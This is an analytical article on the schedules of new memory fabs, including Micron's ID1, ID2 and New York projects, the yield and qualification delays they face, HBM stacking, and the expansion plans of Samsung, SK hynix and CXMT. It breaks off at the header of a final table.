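When Micron announced ID1, it planned to begin construction in early 2023 and start making DRAM there in 2025. The schedule was ambitious but plausible, since TSMC went from the start of construction to production at Kumamoto in 32 months.

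The slump had already begun, though, and Micron had little reason to rush a fab whose chips it might have had to sell at a loss. It was also waiting for its CHIPS Act funding, and did not sign its main agreement with the government until December 2024. Work in Boise continued, but more slowly than Micron had first promised.

In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from ID1 in the second half of 2027. In December it brought the date forward to mid-2027, which is still between one and a half and two and a half years later than the original target of 2025.

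Micron's other new fabs give some idea of how much of the time was necessary. The table counts from ground-breaking, or from the start of construction for ID2. All the end dates are company targets, which Micron may not meet.

| Site | Start | Target for first output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boise, ID1 | September 2022 | Mid-2027 | About 4¾ years |
| Boise, ID2 | 2026 | Late 2028 | 2 to 3 years |
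| Clay, New York, first fab | January 2026 | 2030 | 4 to 5 years |
| Hiroshima | Summer 2026 | Around the end of 2028 | About 2½ years |
| Singapore, NAND | January 2026 | Second half of 2028 | 2½ to 3 years |

ID1 and ID2 are on the same campus and have the same amount of cleanroom, but Micron expects to build ID2 in little more than half the time. Some of the difference comes from Micron's experience building ID1, but most of it probably comes from the market. Micron started ID1 as prices were collapsing and will build ID2 while it can sell everything it makes.

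The Asian projects have their own advantages. Hiroshima's first phase is smaller and adjoins a working DRAM fab. In Singapore, the new fab is inside Micron's existing NAND complex. Micron describes it as the country's first two-story wafer fab, a design that saves land but presumably complicates construction.

### New York and the environmental review

Micron announced the New York complex in October 2022, a month after ID1. It planned to prepare the site in 2023 and begin construction in 2024, but it did not break ground until January 2026.

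The site at Clay was mostly fields, woods and wetlands. New York law requires an environmental impact statement for such a project, and the federal government had to do its own review because Micron wanted CHIPS money and a permit to fill wetlands. The statement had to cover all four fabs over about two decades, including their traffic, water, electricity and effects on wildlife. Officials published a draft in June 2025 and accepted the final version that November.

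Micron could cut down the trees only in winter because endangered bats roost in them during the warmer months. A permit that came in April instead of January would have delayed the cutting until the next winter. The company got its approvals just in time to cut the trees in the winter of 2025–26.

Congress had tried to speed up such projects with an October 2024 law that exempted many CHIPS-funded fabs from federal environmental review, but the exemption mainly covered fabs that began construction by the end of that year. Micron's New York project could not meet the deadline, partly because it was still waiting for the approvals.

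The slump gave Micron less reason to hurry in New York too, so the review may not explain the whole delay. In 2025 the company chose to put ID2 ahead of the first New York fab. If the permits had come through in 2023, Micron might well have cleared the site and then waited, as other chipmakers have done in bad years. Micron could not break ground until the review was finished, but outsiders cannot tell when it would otherwise have started.

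Even counting from ground-breaking, the New York fab will take one to three years longer than ID2, so permits don't explain why it will take so long from here. Micron has no fab nearby to borrow engineers from and has to build most of the site's services from scratch. The later New York fabs should be easier, since the roads and substations will already be there and the review has already covered those fabs.

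The expected opening date is a little unclear. *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026) gives 2029 as the expected start of DRAM production, while Micron's own target is 2030. Both could be right if the first wafers enter the production line late in 2029, but 2030 is the safer date to plan around.

### The four limits Micron named

In June 2026, Micron told investors that four things were holding back new fabs: long construction times around the world, a shortage of workers in critical trades, complicated regulations (including permits), and the need for better energy infrastructure. Micron has an interest in saying so. On the same call it announced 16 strategic customer agreements, which buyers are more likely to sign if they expect supply to stay short. The list may still be right, but each item is worth checking against what has happened at actual sites.

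Long construction times are mostly a result of the other three causes. They can also get longer when every memory maker builds at once, because the companies all need the same specialist contractors, filters, pumps and valves. The slowdown Micron reported in December 2025 covered every region, including those with quick permits and experienced builders, which suggests that fixing American regulations would help less than one might hope.

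The shortage of skilled workers looks like a real constraint, at least in the United States. Fabs need electricians, and pipefitters who can weld a gas line without leaving metal particles inside. Data centers need many of the same electricians, so the AI boom raises demand for memory while making it harder to hire the people who build memory fabs. A shortage of skilled workers can delay a fab, as it did TSMC's in Arizona. In New York, Micron expects to need thousands of skilled workers at the peak. More than 80% of those on site by July 2026 lived in the state, which is encouraging, but the work until then had mostly been excavation, and finding workers to build the cleanroom will be harder.

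Permits clearly mattered in New York but seem to have mattered much less in Boise, where Micron broke ground within weeks of announcing ID1. The delay from permits therefore depends heavily on where a company builds, and companies in a hurry can avoid much of it by expanding their existing sites.

There is little sign so far that electricity has delayed any of Micron's fabs, but it could delay later ones, particularly where they have to wait behind data centers for a grid connection. The four New York fabs could eventually use about 16 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as Vermont and New Hampshire combined. That is an average of about 1.8 gigawatts, or 450 megawatts per fab. Only the first fab's share has to be ready by 2030, and Micron chose Clay partly because there was already a high-voltage substation near the site.

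### Building in other countries

*No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), by John VerWey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the best-known independent comparison of fab construction times. It covers about 635 fabs worldwide begun between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest, averaging 584 days, followed by South Korea with 620, Taiwan with 654 and China with 701, while the United States averaged 736.

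Over the whole period, an American fab took only about four months longer than a Korean one. But the American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, when fabs in China averaged 675 days, about eight months less.

These figures predate the current boom, include many fabs far smaller than ID1, and leave out the time before construction, when the New York project lost three years. On VerWey's measure, ID1 would take about 1,750 days, almost twice the American average for the 2010s. That comparison makes Micron look slower than it is, because the company held the ceremony well before the heaviest work began.

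Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, reported a much wider gap in 2024, with construction taking about 19 months in Taiwan, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Exyte sells construction services and was describing its own experience, so its figures are less systematic than VerWey's. But they are more recent and fit TSMC's experience, which was about three and a half years from construction to production in Arizona and 32 months in Kumamoto. Exyte pointed to slower permits in the West and to Taiwanese crews working day and night. Taiwan also builds fabs constantly, so its contractors can move an experienced crew from one to the next. American contractors had few chances to do that in the 2010s, when companies started only about 22 fabs in the country.

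Judging by Micron's plans, location only partly explains why fabs take years to build. The schedule for ID2, in the United States, is about as short as those for Hiroshima and Singapore. An American site with crews and services already in place may not be much slower than an Asian one, if Micron keeps to its dates.

### How much time can money buy?

Micron's revisions to its Idaho dates are the most direct evidence of how much urgency can speed up a fab. Micron moved its date for ID1 from "the second half of 2027", which could mean any time from July to December, to "mid-2027", which presumably means June or July. That saved six months at most and possibly only a few weeks.

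The company did not explain exactly how. In December 2025, Micron mentioned earlier equipment orders and faster installation as ways to raise its output in general, but they would make sense for ID1 too. The building was well advanced by late 2025, and most of the remaining work was in the cleanroom and on the machines. A company can speed up that work by paying for extra shifts and earlier deliveries, which do little to shorten the time concrete needs to harden.

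It's not clear that Micron brought ID2's opening date forward. In September 2025, when the design had barely begun, Micron said only that ID2 would add capacity "beyond 2028". In December it said that construction would begin in 2026 and that the fab would be operational by the end of 2028. A fab that finishes its first wafers in late 2028 provides nearly all its capacity after that year, so Micron may just have become more specific as the design progressed. If it did bring the date forward, the most likely reasons are that it could reuse much of ID1's design and keep crews on the site, and that the shortage had removed any doubt about needing a second fab.

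Between December 2025 and September 2026, Micron's quarterly revenue roughly quadrupled and its spending plans more than doubled. Each month of extra output had become far more valuable, yet Micron kept the same dates for ID1 and ID2, and the early start on concrete in New York did not bring the 2030 target forward. Micron may be holding some time in reserve in case something goes wrong. But opening ID1 six months sooner would have been well worth another few billion dollars, and Micron had the cash, so more money probably could not have sped it up that much.

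Money helps most before construction begins, when it can pay for land, designs and permits that a company may never use. It can also keep a project moving through a slump, when making more chips looks least worthwhile. If Micron had kept to its 2022 schedule, ID1 would have been producing DRAM before the worst of the shortage. A fab begun in December 2025, after the shortage had become clear, would produce its first wafers around the end of 2028, even on a fairly quick three-year schedule.

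## How long is it from the first wafer to memory that customers can buy?

A new fab's first wafers add almost nothing to the memory supply. Engineers use most of them to find faults in the fab, and customers test some of the chips before deciding whether to buy more. If ID1 finishes its first wafers in mid-2027, buyers should start to get its chips in useful quantities around the beginning of 2028. The fab will probably not reach full output until 2029.

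In 2024 Micron expected its Idaho fab to be operational in 2025 and to start producing DRAM in 2026. AnandTech's *Micron* reported that the company did not expect "meaningful bit supply" from the fab until its 2027 financial year, which began in September 2026. All three dates have since slipped.

### From blank wafer to finished chip

The time a wafer spends in the fab depends mostly on how many patterned layers the chip has. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per layer, including waits between machines. At that rate, a DRAM process with 60 layers takes 60 to 90 days, or about 9 to 13 weeks. Memory makers don't disclose their actual times, but 12 weeks is a reasonable working estimate.

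Wafers spend much of that time waiting for machines. The waits grow as the machines get busier, and makers run their fabs near capacity when prices are high. *Memory Mania*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts utilization at roughly 95% in a boom and as low as 50% in a bad slump. Waits are short in a new fab, but engineers keep stopping the machines to adjust them, so the first wafers aren't necessarily finished quickly.

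Processing also takes longer as memory gets more complicated. TechInsights' *Why Micron's Singapore NAND Expansion Marks a New Phase of Capacity Planning* (2026) argues that Micron's new NAND fab is meant more to keep output from falling as processing slows than to raise output soon.

Finished wafers go to a tester, which presses fine needles against the contacts on each chip and checks its cells. DRAM chips have spare rows and columns of cells, so the maker can save many flawed chips by permanently replacing faulty rows and columns with spares. Other machines grind the wafer thinner, saw it into chips and seal them in packages. The maker then tests the packaged chips, often at high temperature and voltage to catch those that would fail in their first months of use. Chips for PCs and servers usually also go onto modules.

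For conventional DRAM, all this takes perhaps four to six weeks. Micron does much of it in Asia. TrendForce's *Inside Micron's $1 Trillion Market Cap Leap* (2026) calls India and Malaysia key hubs for assembly and testing, and cites an estimate that the Indian plant, which opened in March 2026, could eventually contribute up to 10% of the company's output. A chip made in Boise may therefore fly to Asia and back before going into an American server, though the flights take only days. The whole process, from blank wafer to finished module, takes about four months in a fab where everything works.

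### Yield in a new fab

In a new fab, a lot does not work. A simple model of yield assumes that fatal faults fall on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−chip area × faults per unit of area)

Take a chip of 0.6 square centimeters, so that about 1,100 fit on a wafer. With one fatal fault per square centimeter, 55% of the chips work, or about 600. If engineers get the faults down to 0.2 per square centimeter, 89% work, or about 975. The fab then produces over 60% more memory from the same wafers and machines. (The fault rates are invented, because makers keep the real ones secret.)

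Engineers find many faults by looking at where on the wafer the chips fail. A ring of bad chips near the edge may point to an etching machine, for example, and a line to a robot arm that scratches the surface. But if engineers change an early step, they may not know the full effect until the wafers are finished, up to 12 weeks later. At that pace, they can complete only about four rounds of trial and error a year. Measurements during production give earlier hints, and a busier fab produces more data to learn from.

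In September 2025 Micron said its 1-gamma node had reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous node, but it did not give the yield or the number of months. It also said it was analyzing five times as many wafer images as a year earlier. ID1 should benefit from this experience because Micron can copy settings that work in its other fabs.

Micron would lose some of that advantage if it started ID1 on a newer node. The next one, 1-delta, is due just as ID1 opens. EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) puts its gain in bit density in the mid-20% range. With 25% more bits per wafer, 1-delta would need a yield of only 72% to match the output of 1-gamma at 90%. That might make it worth debugging a new process on new machines.

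### Why customers test a new fab's chips

A chip from ID1 may have the same design as one from Taiwan, but different machines made it. A tiny difference in one film can make cells lose their charge faster, especially when they are hot. Faulty DRAM can crash a server or, worse, corrupt data without anyone noticing. A cloud company that buys hundreds of thousands of modules wants to find such faults before installing them, so it qualifies the new fab's chips first.

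The memory maker first runs its own reliability tests. In one standard test, chips from several batches run at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to simulate years of use. Extra money or staff can't shorten it. Customers then test the chips in their own systems, which can take a few weeks to several months. Carmakers tend to take even longer because their parts have to last well over a decade.

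Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that customer qualifications would follow ID1's first wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details new U.S. fab projects*. If packaging takes five weeks, the reliability test six weeks and customer qualification two to three months, the first large sales would come about five months after the first wafers. Some of this work can overlap, but a failed test could add months because a corrected batch of wafers takes another 12 weeks.

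Until customers approve the fab, Micron can keep making wafers and store the chips, betting that they will pass. That would give it stock to sell as soon as approval comes, but probably not much. According to TrendForce (2026), Micron marketing executive Christopher Moore said in January 2026 that the shortage was unlikely to ease before 2028, partly because of certification and the complexity of expanding fabs.

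### The extra steps for HBM

HBM takes longer to make and can go wrong in more ways. While the wafer is still in the fab, machines etch thousands of narrow holes into each chip, line them with insulation and fill them with copper. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals between the layers of the finished stack. The holes initially go only partway through the wafer, so machines attach the wafer to a stiff carrier and grind down its back until the copper shows. This thins the wafer from about 775 micrometers to roughly 30 to 50, which makes it flexible and very easy to crack.

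After sawing, a machine stacks the chips on a base die, the bottom chip that communicates with the processor. Micron's first HBM4 product has 12 layers of DRAM. The machine bonds the layers with heat and pressure, and thousands of metal bumps on each layer have to line up to within a few micrometers. The maker then seals the stack and tests it again. HBM typically takes about six months to make, from blank wafer to finished stack.

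Nobody can take a finished stack apart to replace a bad layer. If each of 12 layers is good with probability 0.99, and faults in different layers are independent, the share of good stacks is:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

If 99% of layers are good, 100 stacks of 12 layers contain about 12 bad layers. Those spoil about 11 stacks, so the maker loses roughly 124 good chips along with the bad ones. At 98% per layer, only 78% of stacks are good, and at 95%, only 54%. Taller stacks fail more often. At 99% per layer, only 85% of 16-layer stacks would be good. Micron is already sending customers 16-layer samples, according to AllMind's *Micron Technology (MU) Ramping Up Production For NVDA's Next-Gen Vera Rubin Systems*.

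Makers test the chips before stacking them and build in spare connections, so a single fault does not always ruin the stack. But some faults arise during thinning and bonding, and others show up only when the complete stack runs at full speed.

Processor makers such as Nvidia then test each supplier's HBM in their own packages and systems before buying in volume. They do this because a packaging company, usually TSMC, mounts several stacks next to each AI processor, and one bad stack can ruin the whole package, including a processor worth far more than the memory.

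Micron has to repeat these tests for every generation of HBM, and its roadmap has a new one each year, from HBM4E in 2027 to HBM6 in 2030. Customers order before the tests are over. In AllMind's June transcript, *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, a Micron executive said customers were already asking for volumes of HBM4E, which the company had yet to qualify. By the end of September, most of Micron's 2027 HBM supply was under agreement, 鲍 reported. If a product fails, the maker can't sell the chips as DDR5 because the design is different. To make conventional memory instead, it has to start new wafers and wait about four more months.

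### Micron's HBM4 and Vera Rubin

The risk looked real in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that Micron had lost its place as an HBM4 supplier for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. In late 2025, Nvidia had tentatively given Micron about 20% of the volume, SK hynix a share in the mid-50s percent and Samsung one in the mid-20s, according to Korean press reports that TrendForce cited. DIGITIMES reported in January that Micron planned to process 15,000 HBM4 wafers a month in 2026, over a quarter of its estimated HBM output.

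Lahiri (2026) reported on February 9, in *Micron Shut Out Of Nvidia's HBM4 Plan As Specs Get Tougher*, that SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of Micron's share of Nvidia's HBM4 orders to zero. Nvidia wanted more than 11 gigabits per second from each connection, and Micron's engineering samples were too slow. SemiMedia (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis blamed problems with speed and heat on Micron's base die design and its slower move to advanced process nodes. SemiAnalysis expected SK hynix to get about 70% of the first year's orders and Samsung the rest. Micron would still supply low-power DRAM for the CPUs in Nvidia's system.

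Two days later, Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, called recent reports "inaccurate". Financial News (2026) quoted him as saying that Micron was already mass-producing HBM4 and shipping it to customers, a quarter earlier than planned. He did not name the customers. Most people assumed that Nvidia was one of them, but his reply could have been true even if Nvidia was not a customer.

TrendForce took a middle position that week, reporting in *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) that all three makers were in the last stages of validation and should finish by the second quarter, with Samsung first. Micron's rivals had also run into trouble. According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), Samsung had needed to fix a heat problem and SK hynix had sent new samples, while Micron was only slightly behind.

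Later evidence supports Micron. On March 16 it announced high-volume production of HBM4 for Vera Rubin (NewMaxx, 2026, *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin*). In May its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said that shipments for the platform had begun in March. According to Otto (2026), in *Micron*, he also said that they were growing about twice as fast as shipments of the previous product had, and that yields were improving faster than expected. In June Constantin (2026), in *Micron's revenue quadrupled*, wrote that HBM4 for Nvidia and Google had helped push Micron's margins to a record.

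So the forecast of zero was almost certainly wrong. It is less clear how much Nvidia bought, because most of this evidence comes from Micron and none of it gives Micron's share. That share could be well below the 20% that Nvidia reportedly had in mind.

SemiAnalysis may also have been right about the early samples. Wccftech's *The memory industry is at a turning point with HBM4* reported that Micron had redesigned the base die and was aiming for Nvidia's qualification tests in the second quarter. That is hard to reconcile with volume shipments in March, unless Micron started shipping before Nvidia had finished testing. Both companies would have had reason to risk that during a shortage.

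### How much ID1 could add by 2029

A rough calculation of ID1's effect on world supply needs four assumptions:

- ID1 finishes its first wafers at the end of June 2027, in line with Micron's target.
- At full volume it produces 90,000 wafers a month.
- Output rises in a straight line and reaches that volume after two years.
- The world's DRAM makers can process 1.74 million wafers a month at the end of 2027, 1.82 million at the end of 2028 and 1.91 million at the end of 2029.

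The 90,000 is an estimate based on the size of the cleanroom. Wccftech's *Memory Makers Rush to Build New Facilities* gives a rough estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 wafers a month for the two Boise fabs, or 75,000 to 100,000 each. (It also forecasts full output at both in the second half of 2027, which can't be right, since ID2's first wafers are due in late 2028.) Micron's site at Tongluo in Taiwan supports a similar estimate. Many people expected it to reach about 90,000 wafers a month, according to SemiAnalysis posts collected by PulseAugur. Rallies' *Micron Plans $1.8B Taiwan Fab Expansion, Analysts Forecast 13.9% Upside Into 2027* puts the site's existing and planned cleanrooms at a combined 570,000 square feet. Scaling Tongluo's 90,000 wafers up to ID1's 600,000 square feet gives about 95,000 a month.

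The nearest comparison for the length of the ramp is a new SK hynix fab in South Korea. *fab pipeline*, an online project list and not a strong source, lists it as going from pilot operation in May 2026 to 50,000 or 60,000 wafers a month by mid-2027. At that pace ID1 would need about 21 months, and two years allows a little extra for the shortage of skilled workers in the United States.

A director of the industry association SEMI, quoted by SemiWiki (2026), expected world DRAM capacity to grow by 4.8% a year and reach about 2 million wafers a month in 2030. The figures above are calculated backward from that forecast.

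The table gives ID1's monthly wafer output and its share of the world total. In the second row, the ramp takes three years instead of two, and in the third, it takes two years but starts a year late.

| Case | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ramp | 22,500 (1.3%) | 67,500 (3.7%) | 90,000 (4.7%) |
| Three-year ramp | 15,000 (0.9%) | 45,000 (2.5%) | 75,000 (3.9%) |
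| First wafers a year late | 0 | 22,500 (1.2%) | 67,500 (3.5%) |

The slower ramp would reduce world output by 22,500 wafers a month at the end of 2028, and the gap would peak at 30,000 in mid-2029. The late start would reduce output by 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. Both scenarios are plausible, given that Micron once expected this fab to be producing DRAM in 2026.

The figures for 2027 overstate what buyers will receive that year, because almost all of those chips will still be in packaging or qualification. Low yields would reduce the figures further. If 60% of ID1's chips work at the end of 2027, compared with 90% at established fabs, its share falls from 1.3% to 0.9%.

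Wafer counts may understate the fab's contribution by 2029, because newer nodes produce more bits per wafer. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung's 1c node produces about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a, which is two generations older. If ID1's wafers hold 30% more bits than the world average, the fab would supply about 6% of the world's DRAM bits at the end of 2029. Using those wafers for HBM would lower that share.

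SEMI's total may be too low. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025) cites a Korean report that SK hynix would reach about 600,000 wafers a month in late 2026 and Samsung about 650,000. SEMI's growth rate implies a world total of about 1.66 million that year, which leaves only about 410,000 for Micron, CXMT and all other makers. If the true total is 15% higher every year, ID1's share at the end of 2029 falls from 4.7% to 4.1%.

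In any of these cases, ID1 is a large fab. SEMI forecasts that the world will add only about 85,000 wafers a month of capacity each year, slightly less than ID1 would make at full volume. But even with the two-year ramp, its share of world output would rise by only about 2.4 percentage points during 2028, while demand for DRAM grew by more than 20% in 2025.

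## What are the other memory makers building?

Samsung and SK hynix should add much more DRAM than Micron before 2028. SK hynix had a new fab almost ready when the shortage began, and Samsung had an unfinished one to go back to. Both have since announced much larger projects, but most of those will produce nothing until 2029 or later, and some are packaging plants or NAND fabs, which add no DRAM at all. (A trillion won was worth about $750 million in late October 2026.)

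### The Korean reports of February 2026

That month, the Korean press reported that both companies were rushing to finish cleanrooms. According to The Financial News' *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron race to secure cleanrooms* (2026), Samsung had moved up the cleanroom work at P5, the fifth production line at its Pyeongtaek complex, by more than six months, to the third quarter of 2026. It now hoped to start mass production there at the end of 2027 instead of early 2028. Under this approach, which Samsung calls "Shell First", it builds cleanrooms before it has the demand to fill them. To save more time, it also planned to install P5's gas and chemical systems during the structural work.

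SK hynix had moved up the second cleanroom at M15X, its new fab in Cheongju, from April to March. The Financial News also gave May 2027 as the target for the company's first fab at Yongin, a new complex south of Seoul, but the target had already moved to February 2027. An SK hynix executive gave the earlier date in January, in Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026), and the company confirmed it on the day the Financial News article appeared.

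SK hynix also added 21.6 trillion won for the Yongin fab, to be spent by the end of 2030, bringing the total to 31 trillion won, according to Argus Media's *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026).

### SK hynix

M15X is the only one of these fabs that has already added much memory. It makes DRAM wafers, mainly for HBM. *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (2026) puts the investment at more than 20 trillion won. SK hynix began installing machines in October 2025 and planned to start the first wafers in February 2026. In March, SemiWiki carried a report that the company would add capacity for up to 70,000 wafers a month there during the year, after reaching 10,000 in 2025. SK hynix told investors in October that M15X would be full by the end of the year, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026).

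If so, M15X will have taken about ten months to go from its first wafers to full capacity, less than half the time assumed above for Micron's ID1. At that pace, ID1 would reach its estimated 90,000 wafers a month in spring 2028, and its share of world DRAM wafers at the end of that year would be 4.9% instead of 3.7%. But SK hynix could staff M15X from its neighboring fabs and use a DRAM process it was already running in volume elsewhere. Micron will have its process development engineers in Boise, but no large working DRAM fab nearby.

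The first Yongin fab, Y1, will also make DRAM wafers. Its first cleanroom will be empty when it opens in February 2027, and SemiWiki reports that machines will be installed from the second quarter. At M15X, the first wafers entered the line about four months after the first machines were installed. If Yongin takes as long, and processing takes another 12 weeks, the first wafers would be finished around the end of 2027. They could come somewhat sooner, since Longport's *Samsung and SK Hynix "adjust strategy"* relayed a Chosun Ilbo report that SK hynix was preparing to begin trial runs early.

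Longport describes Y1 as a three-story building six times the size of M15X, with six cleanrooms, so each cleanroom should hold roughly as much as M15X does. On that basis, the whole fab could eventually process more than 400,000 wafers a month, about a quarter of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026. SK hynix will need years to reach that capacity. TrendForce reported in July that the company was due to begin work on the second and third cleanrooms only in the second half of 2026.

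The 31 trillion won for Y1 mainly pays for the building and cleanrooms, and the machines will cost far more. At six times the price of M15X, a full Y1 would cost about 120 trillion won. TrendForce cites an industry estimate of 600 trillion won for the four fabs SK hynix plans at Yongin, or 150 trillion each. The announced sum may therefore be only a fifth to a quarter of Y1's full cost, so comparing it with Micron's $50 billion for Boise, which includes the machines, is misleading.

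SK hynix approved two more fabs in August, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). Y2, the second Yongin fab, will make DRAM and has a budget of 35.2 trillion won. Construction is due to begin in July 2027, and the first cleanroom is due to open in June 2029. M17, in Cheongju, will make NAND and has a budget of 19.1 trillion won. Its first cleanroom is due in December 2028. SK hynix wants to finish all four Yongin fabs by 2033, 12 years earlier than it once planned.

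In January 2026, SK hynix also announced P&T7, a 19 trillion won packaging plant in Cheongju that is easy to confuse with these fabs. Digital Today reported that the company would break ground in April 2026 and finish at the end of 2027. Because P&T7 will package HBM made from M15X's chips, adding the output of the two plants would count the same memory twice. Their combined cost still gives a fair idea of what SK hynix is spending in Cheongju.

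The Indiana plant will also do only packaging. When SK hynix announced the plant in April 2024, it expected to spend $3.87 billion and start production in the second half of 2028. Unless the company also builds a fab in the United States, the DRAM chips will have to come from South Korea.

More packaging can still help AI customers, because some want more stacks with fewer layers. SK hynix said in October that customers were choosing these shorter stacks to build more AI systems from a limited supply of HBM. With 1,200 good DRAM chips, a maker can build 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 stacks of eight. The 150 stacks need 50% more base dies and more packaging work, but they use the same amount of DRAM.

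### Samsung

Samsung has more ways to add DRAM capacity in existing buildings than SK hynix. At P4, the fab before P5 at Pyeongtaek, it has been installing lines for 1c, its newest DRAM node. Longport reported in February that production on those lines would start in the fourth quarter of 2026, earlier than first planned. P4 will probably be Samsung's largest source of new DRAM wafers in 2027.

Samsung planned to use much of its DRAM capacity for HBM. The January report on HBM production put its HBM capacity at 170,000 wafers a month, rising 47% to 250,000 by the end of 2026. If Samsung's total DRAM capacity reached about 650,000 wafers a month by then, as another Korean report forecast, HBM would take up 38% of it. Samsung can get some of the extra 80,000 wafers by switching existing lines from conventional DRAM, but each line it switches reduces the total number of bits it makes.

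Samsung has not confirmed that it reached 250,000, but its sales suggest that it has expanded quickly. Its HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter and made up 60% of its HBM revenue, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). Samsung also aimed to raise its share of the HBM market to its share of the overall DRAM market in the second half of the year, and believed it had done so by September.

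The timing of P5 is less clear. TrendForce's *Memory Giants' HBM Cleanroom Race* (2026), a summary of the February reports, says the cleanroom will be finished in the third quarter of 2026, whereas The Financial News says only that construction will move to that quarter. The later date for completion looks right, because TrendForce reported in August that Samsung had begun the main construction in July and had completed the exterior. SemiWiki's report puts mass production in late 2028, a year after the target in The Financial News. Both could be roughly correct if Samsung finishes a few wafers at the end of 2027 and needs most of 2028 to reach large volumes.

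Samsung stopped building P5 in 2024. It left the site idle for nearly two years during a market downturn and resumed work in late 2025, according to The Standard's *Samsung SK Hynix mega South Korea chips gamble tests optimism*. Without the pause, Samsung could probably have had P5 producing DRAM in 2026. The pause was a similar mistake to Micron's slow start on ID1.

Samsung is also preparing a twin fab, P5 Fab 2, formerly called P6. The two will together cost more than 160 trillion won, according to a Korean report cited in Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*. They will eventually match the combined capacity of P1 through P4, according to TrendForce's August report. Samsung had planned to build them one after the other but switched to building them in parallel after a government request. Borecraft expected Samsung to break ground on Fab 2 in July, but in August it was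 reportedly still preparing to start, so the fab is unlikely to add much output before 2029.

The date for Samsung's first fab in its own part of Yongin has moved up from 2030 or 2031 to 2029. The Financial News (2026) reported in July that the new date depends on buying the land, building a 3-gigawatt gas power plant early and getting water to the site on time. The government first planned that complex for processors, so the fab may not add any DRAM.

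These projects have made 2026 a record year for Samsung's spending, though the published totals vary with what they include. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) reported in March that the company would spend more than 110 trillion won on chip capacity and research. In October Samsung put its 2026 capital spending at 84.4 trillion won, including 76.8 trillion (about $57 billion) for chips. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that SK hynix had budgeted at least 40 trillion won, roughly half of Samsung's capital spending on chips. But Samsung's figure includes a fab in Taylor, Texas, that makes processors designed by other companies.

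Much of Samsung's spending came late in the year. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*, reports 52.8 trillion won of chip spending in the first nine months. A Chinese transcript of Samsung's October call gives 27.2 trillion for the third quarter. If Samsung meets its full-year target, it will have spent twice as much in the second half as in the first. Machines bought that late can add little to output before 2027.

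### The 800 trillion won plan

On June 29, 2026, Samsung and SK hynix announced that they would invest a combined 800 trillion won ($518 billion at the time) in a new chipmaking hub in southwestern South Korea, according to AP's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026). The plan calls for four memory fabs, two for each company, and is more than two and a half times the size of Micron's original US plan. But Futurum expects construction in the mid-2030s, so the plan will do little to end the shortage.

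It is unclear what the 800 trillion won covers. Futurum includes subsidies, infrastructure and a packaging hub in that figure, while TrendForce, citing the Korean trade publication The Elec, lists 81 trillion won for packaging separately. AP describes the full sum as company investment. Samsung also said its spending could change with market conditions, and SK hynix said it would watch demand before deciding how much to invest.

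### CXMT

China's CXMT has the best chance of adding a lot of DRAM that the big three do not control. Most estimates from 2025 put its capacity between 200,000 and 300,000 wafers a month, or 12% to 18% of SEMI's implied world total for 2026. Its share of DRAM revenue was only 9% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because it gets fewer bits from each wafer and sells very little HBM.

The chips CXMT was selling in 2025 used a process of about 16 nanometers, similar to one that the big three introduced around 2019. The big three have since advanced three generations, but CXMT can make DDR5 and phone memory that work well enough for most buyers.

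In November 2026, 高启全, former president of the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya, described CXMT's plan for ten fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and other places. Most of the capacity would become available over the next two years, according to EconoTimes' *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices*. He expected the fabs to lower contract prices if they succeeded, but he saw this as a medium-term risk rather than an imminent one.

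The account gives no size or cost for the fabs, and "ten" may count phases of one site as separate fabs. If each processed just 50,000 wafers a month, together they would add 500,000 a month, about twice the capacity CXMT had built in its first decade. China can put up the buildings by the end of 2028, but filling them with machines by then would be much harder.

The United States began restricting exports of equipment for advanced DRAM to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in December 2024. ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines there. CXMT can still use older lithography machines and buy more equipment from Chinese suppliers, but the controls make it harder to reach newer nodes, which provide much of the industry's bit growth. The controls also threaten CXMT's supply of parts for the American machines it already owns.

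Foreign buyers have their own reasons to be cautious about CXMT. From December 2027, a US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain its chips. A PC maker that sells the same models to agencies and to the public may prefer to avoid the chips, and large customers worry that further sanctions could interrupt deliveries. High prices make buyers more willing to accept these risks, but a company designing a product for 2028 has to consider what the rules will be then.

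CXMT could ease the shortage in the United States without selling chips there, as long as its chips are good enough to replace imports in China. When a Chinese phone maker buys from CXMT, it needs less memory from Samsung, which can sell the difference to someone else. CXMT will help HBM buyers much less, because its technology is further behind in HBM.

### What can produce in 2027 and 2028

The table gives the latest reported plan for each project. Some companies announce when a cleanroom will open, while others announce when production will start, which is normally several months later.

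| Project | What it makes | Cost | Expected timing | Source and date |
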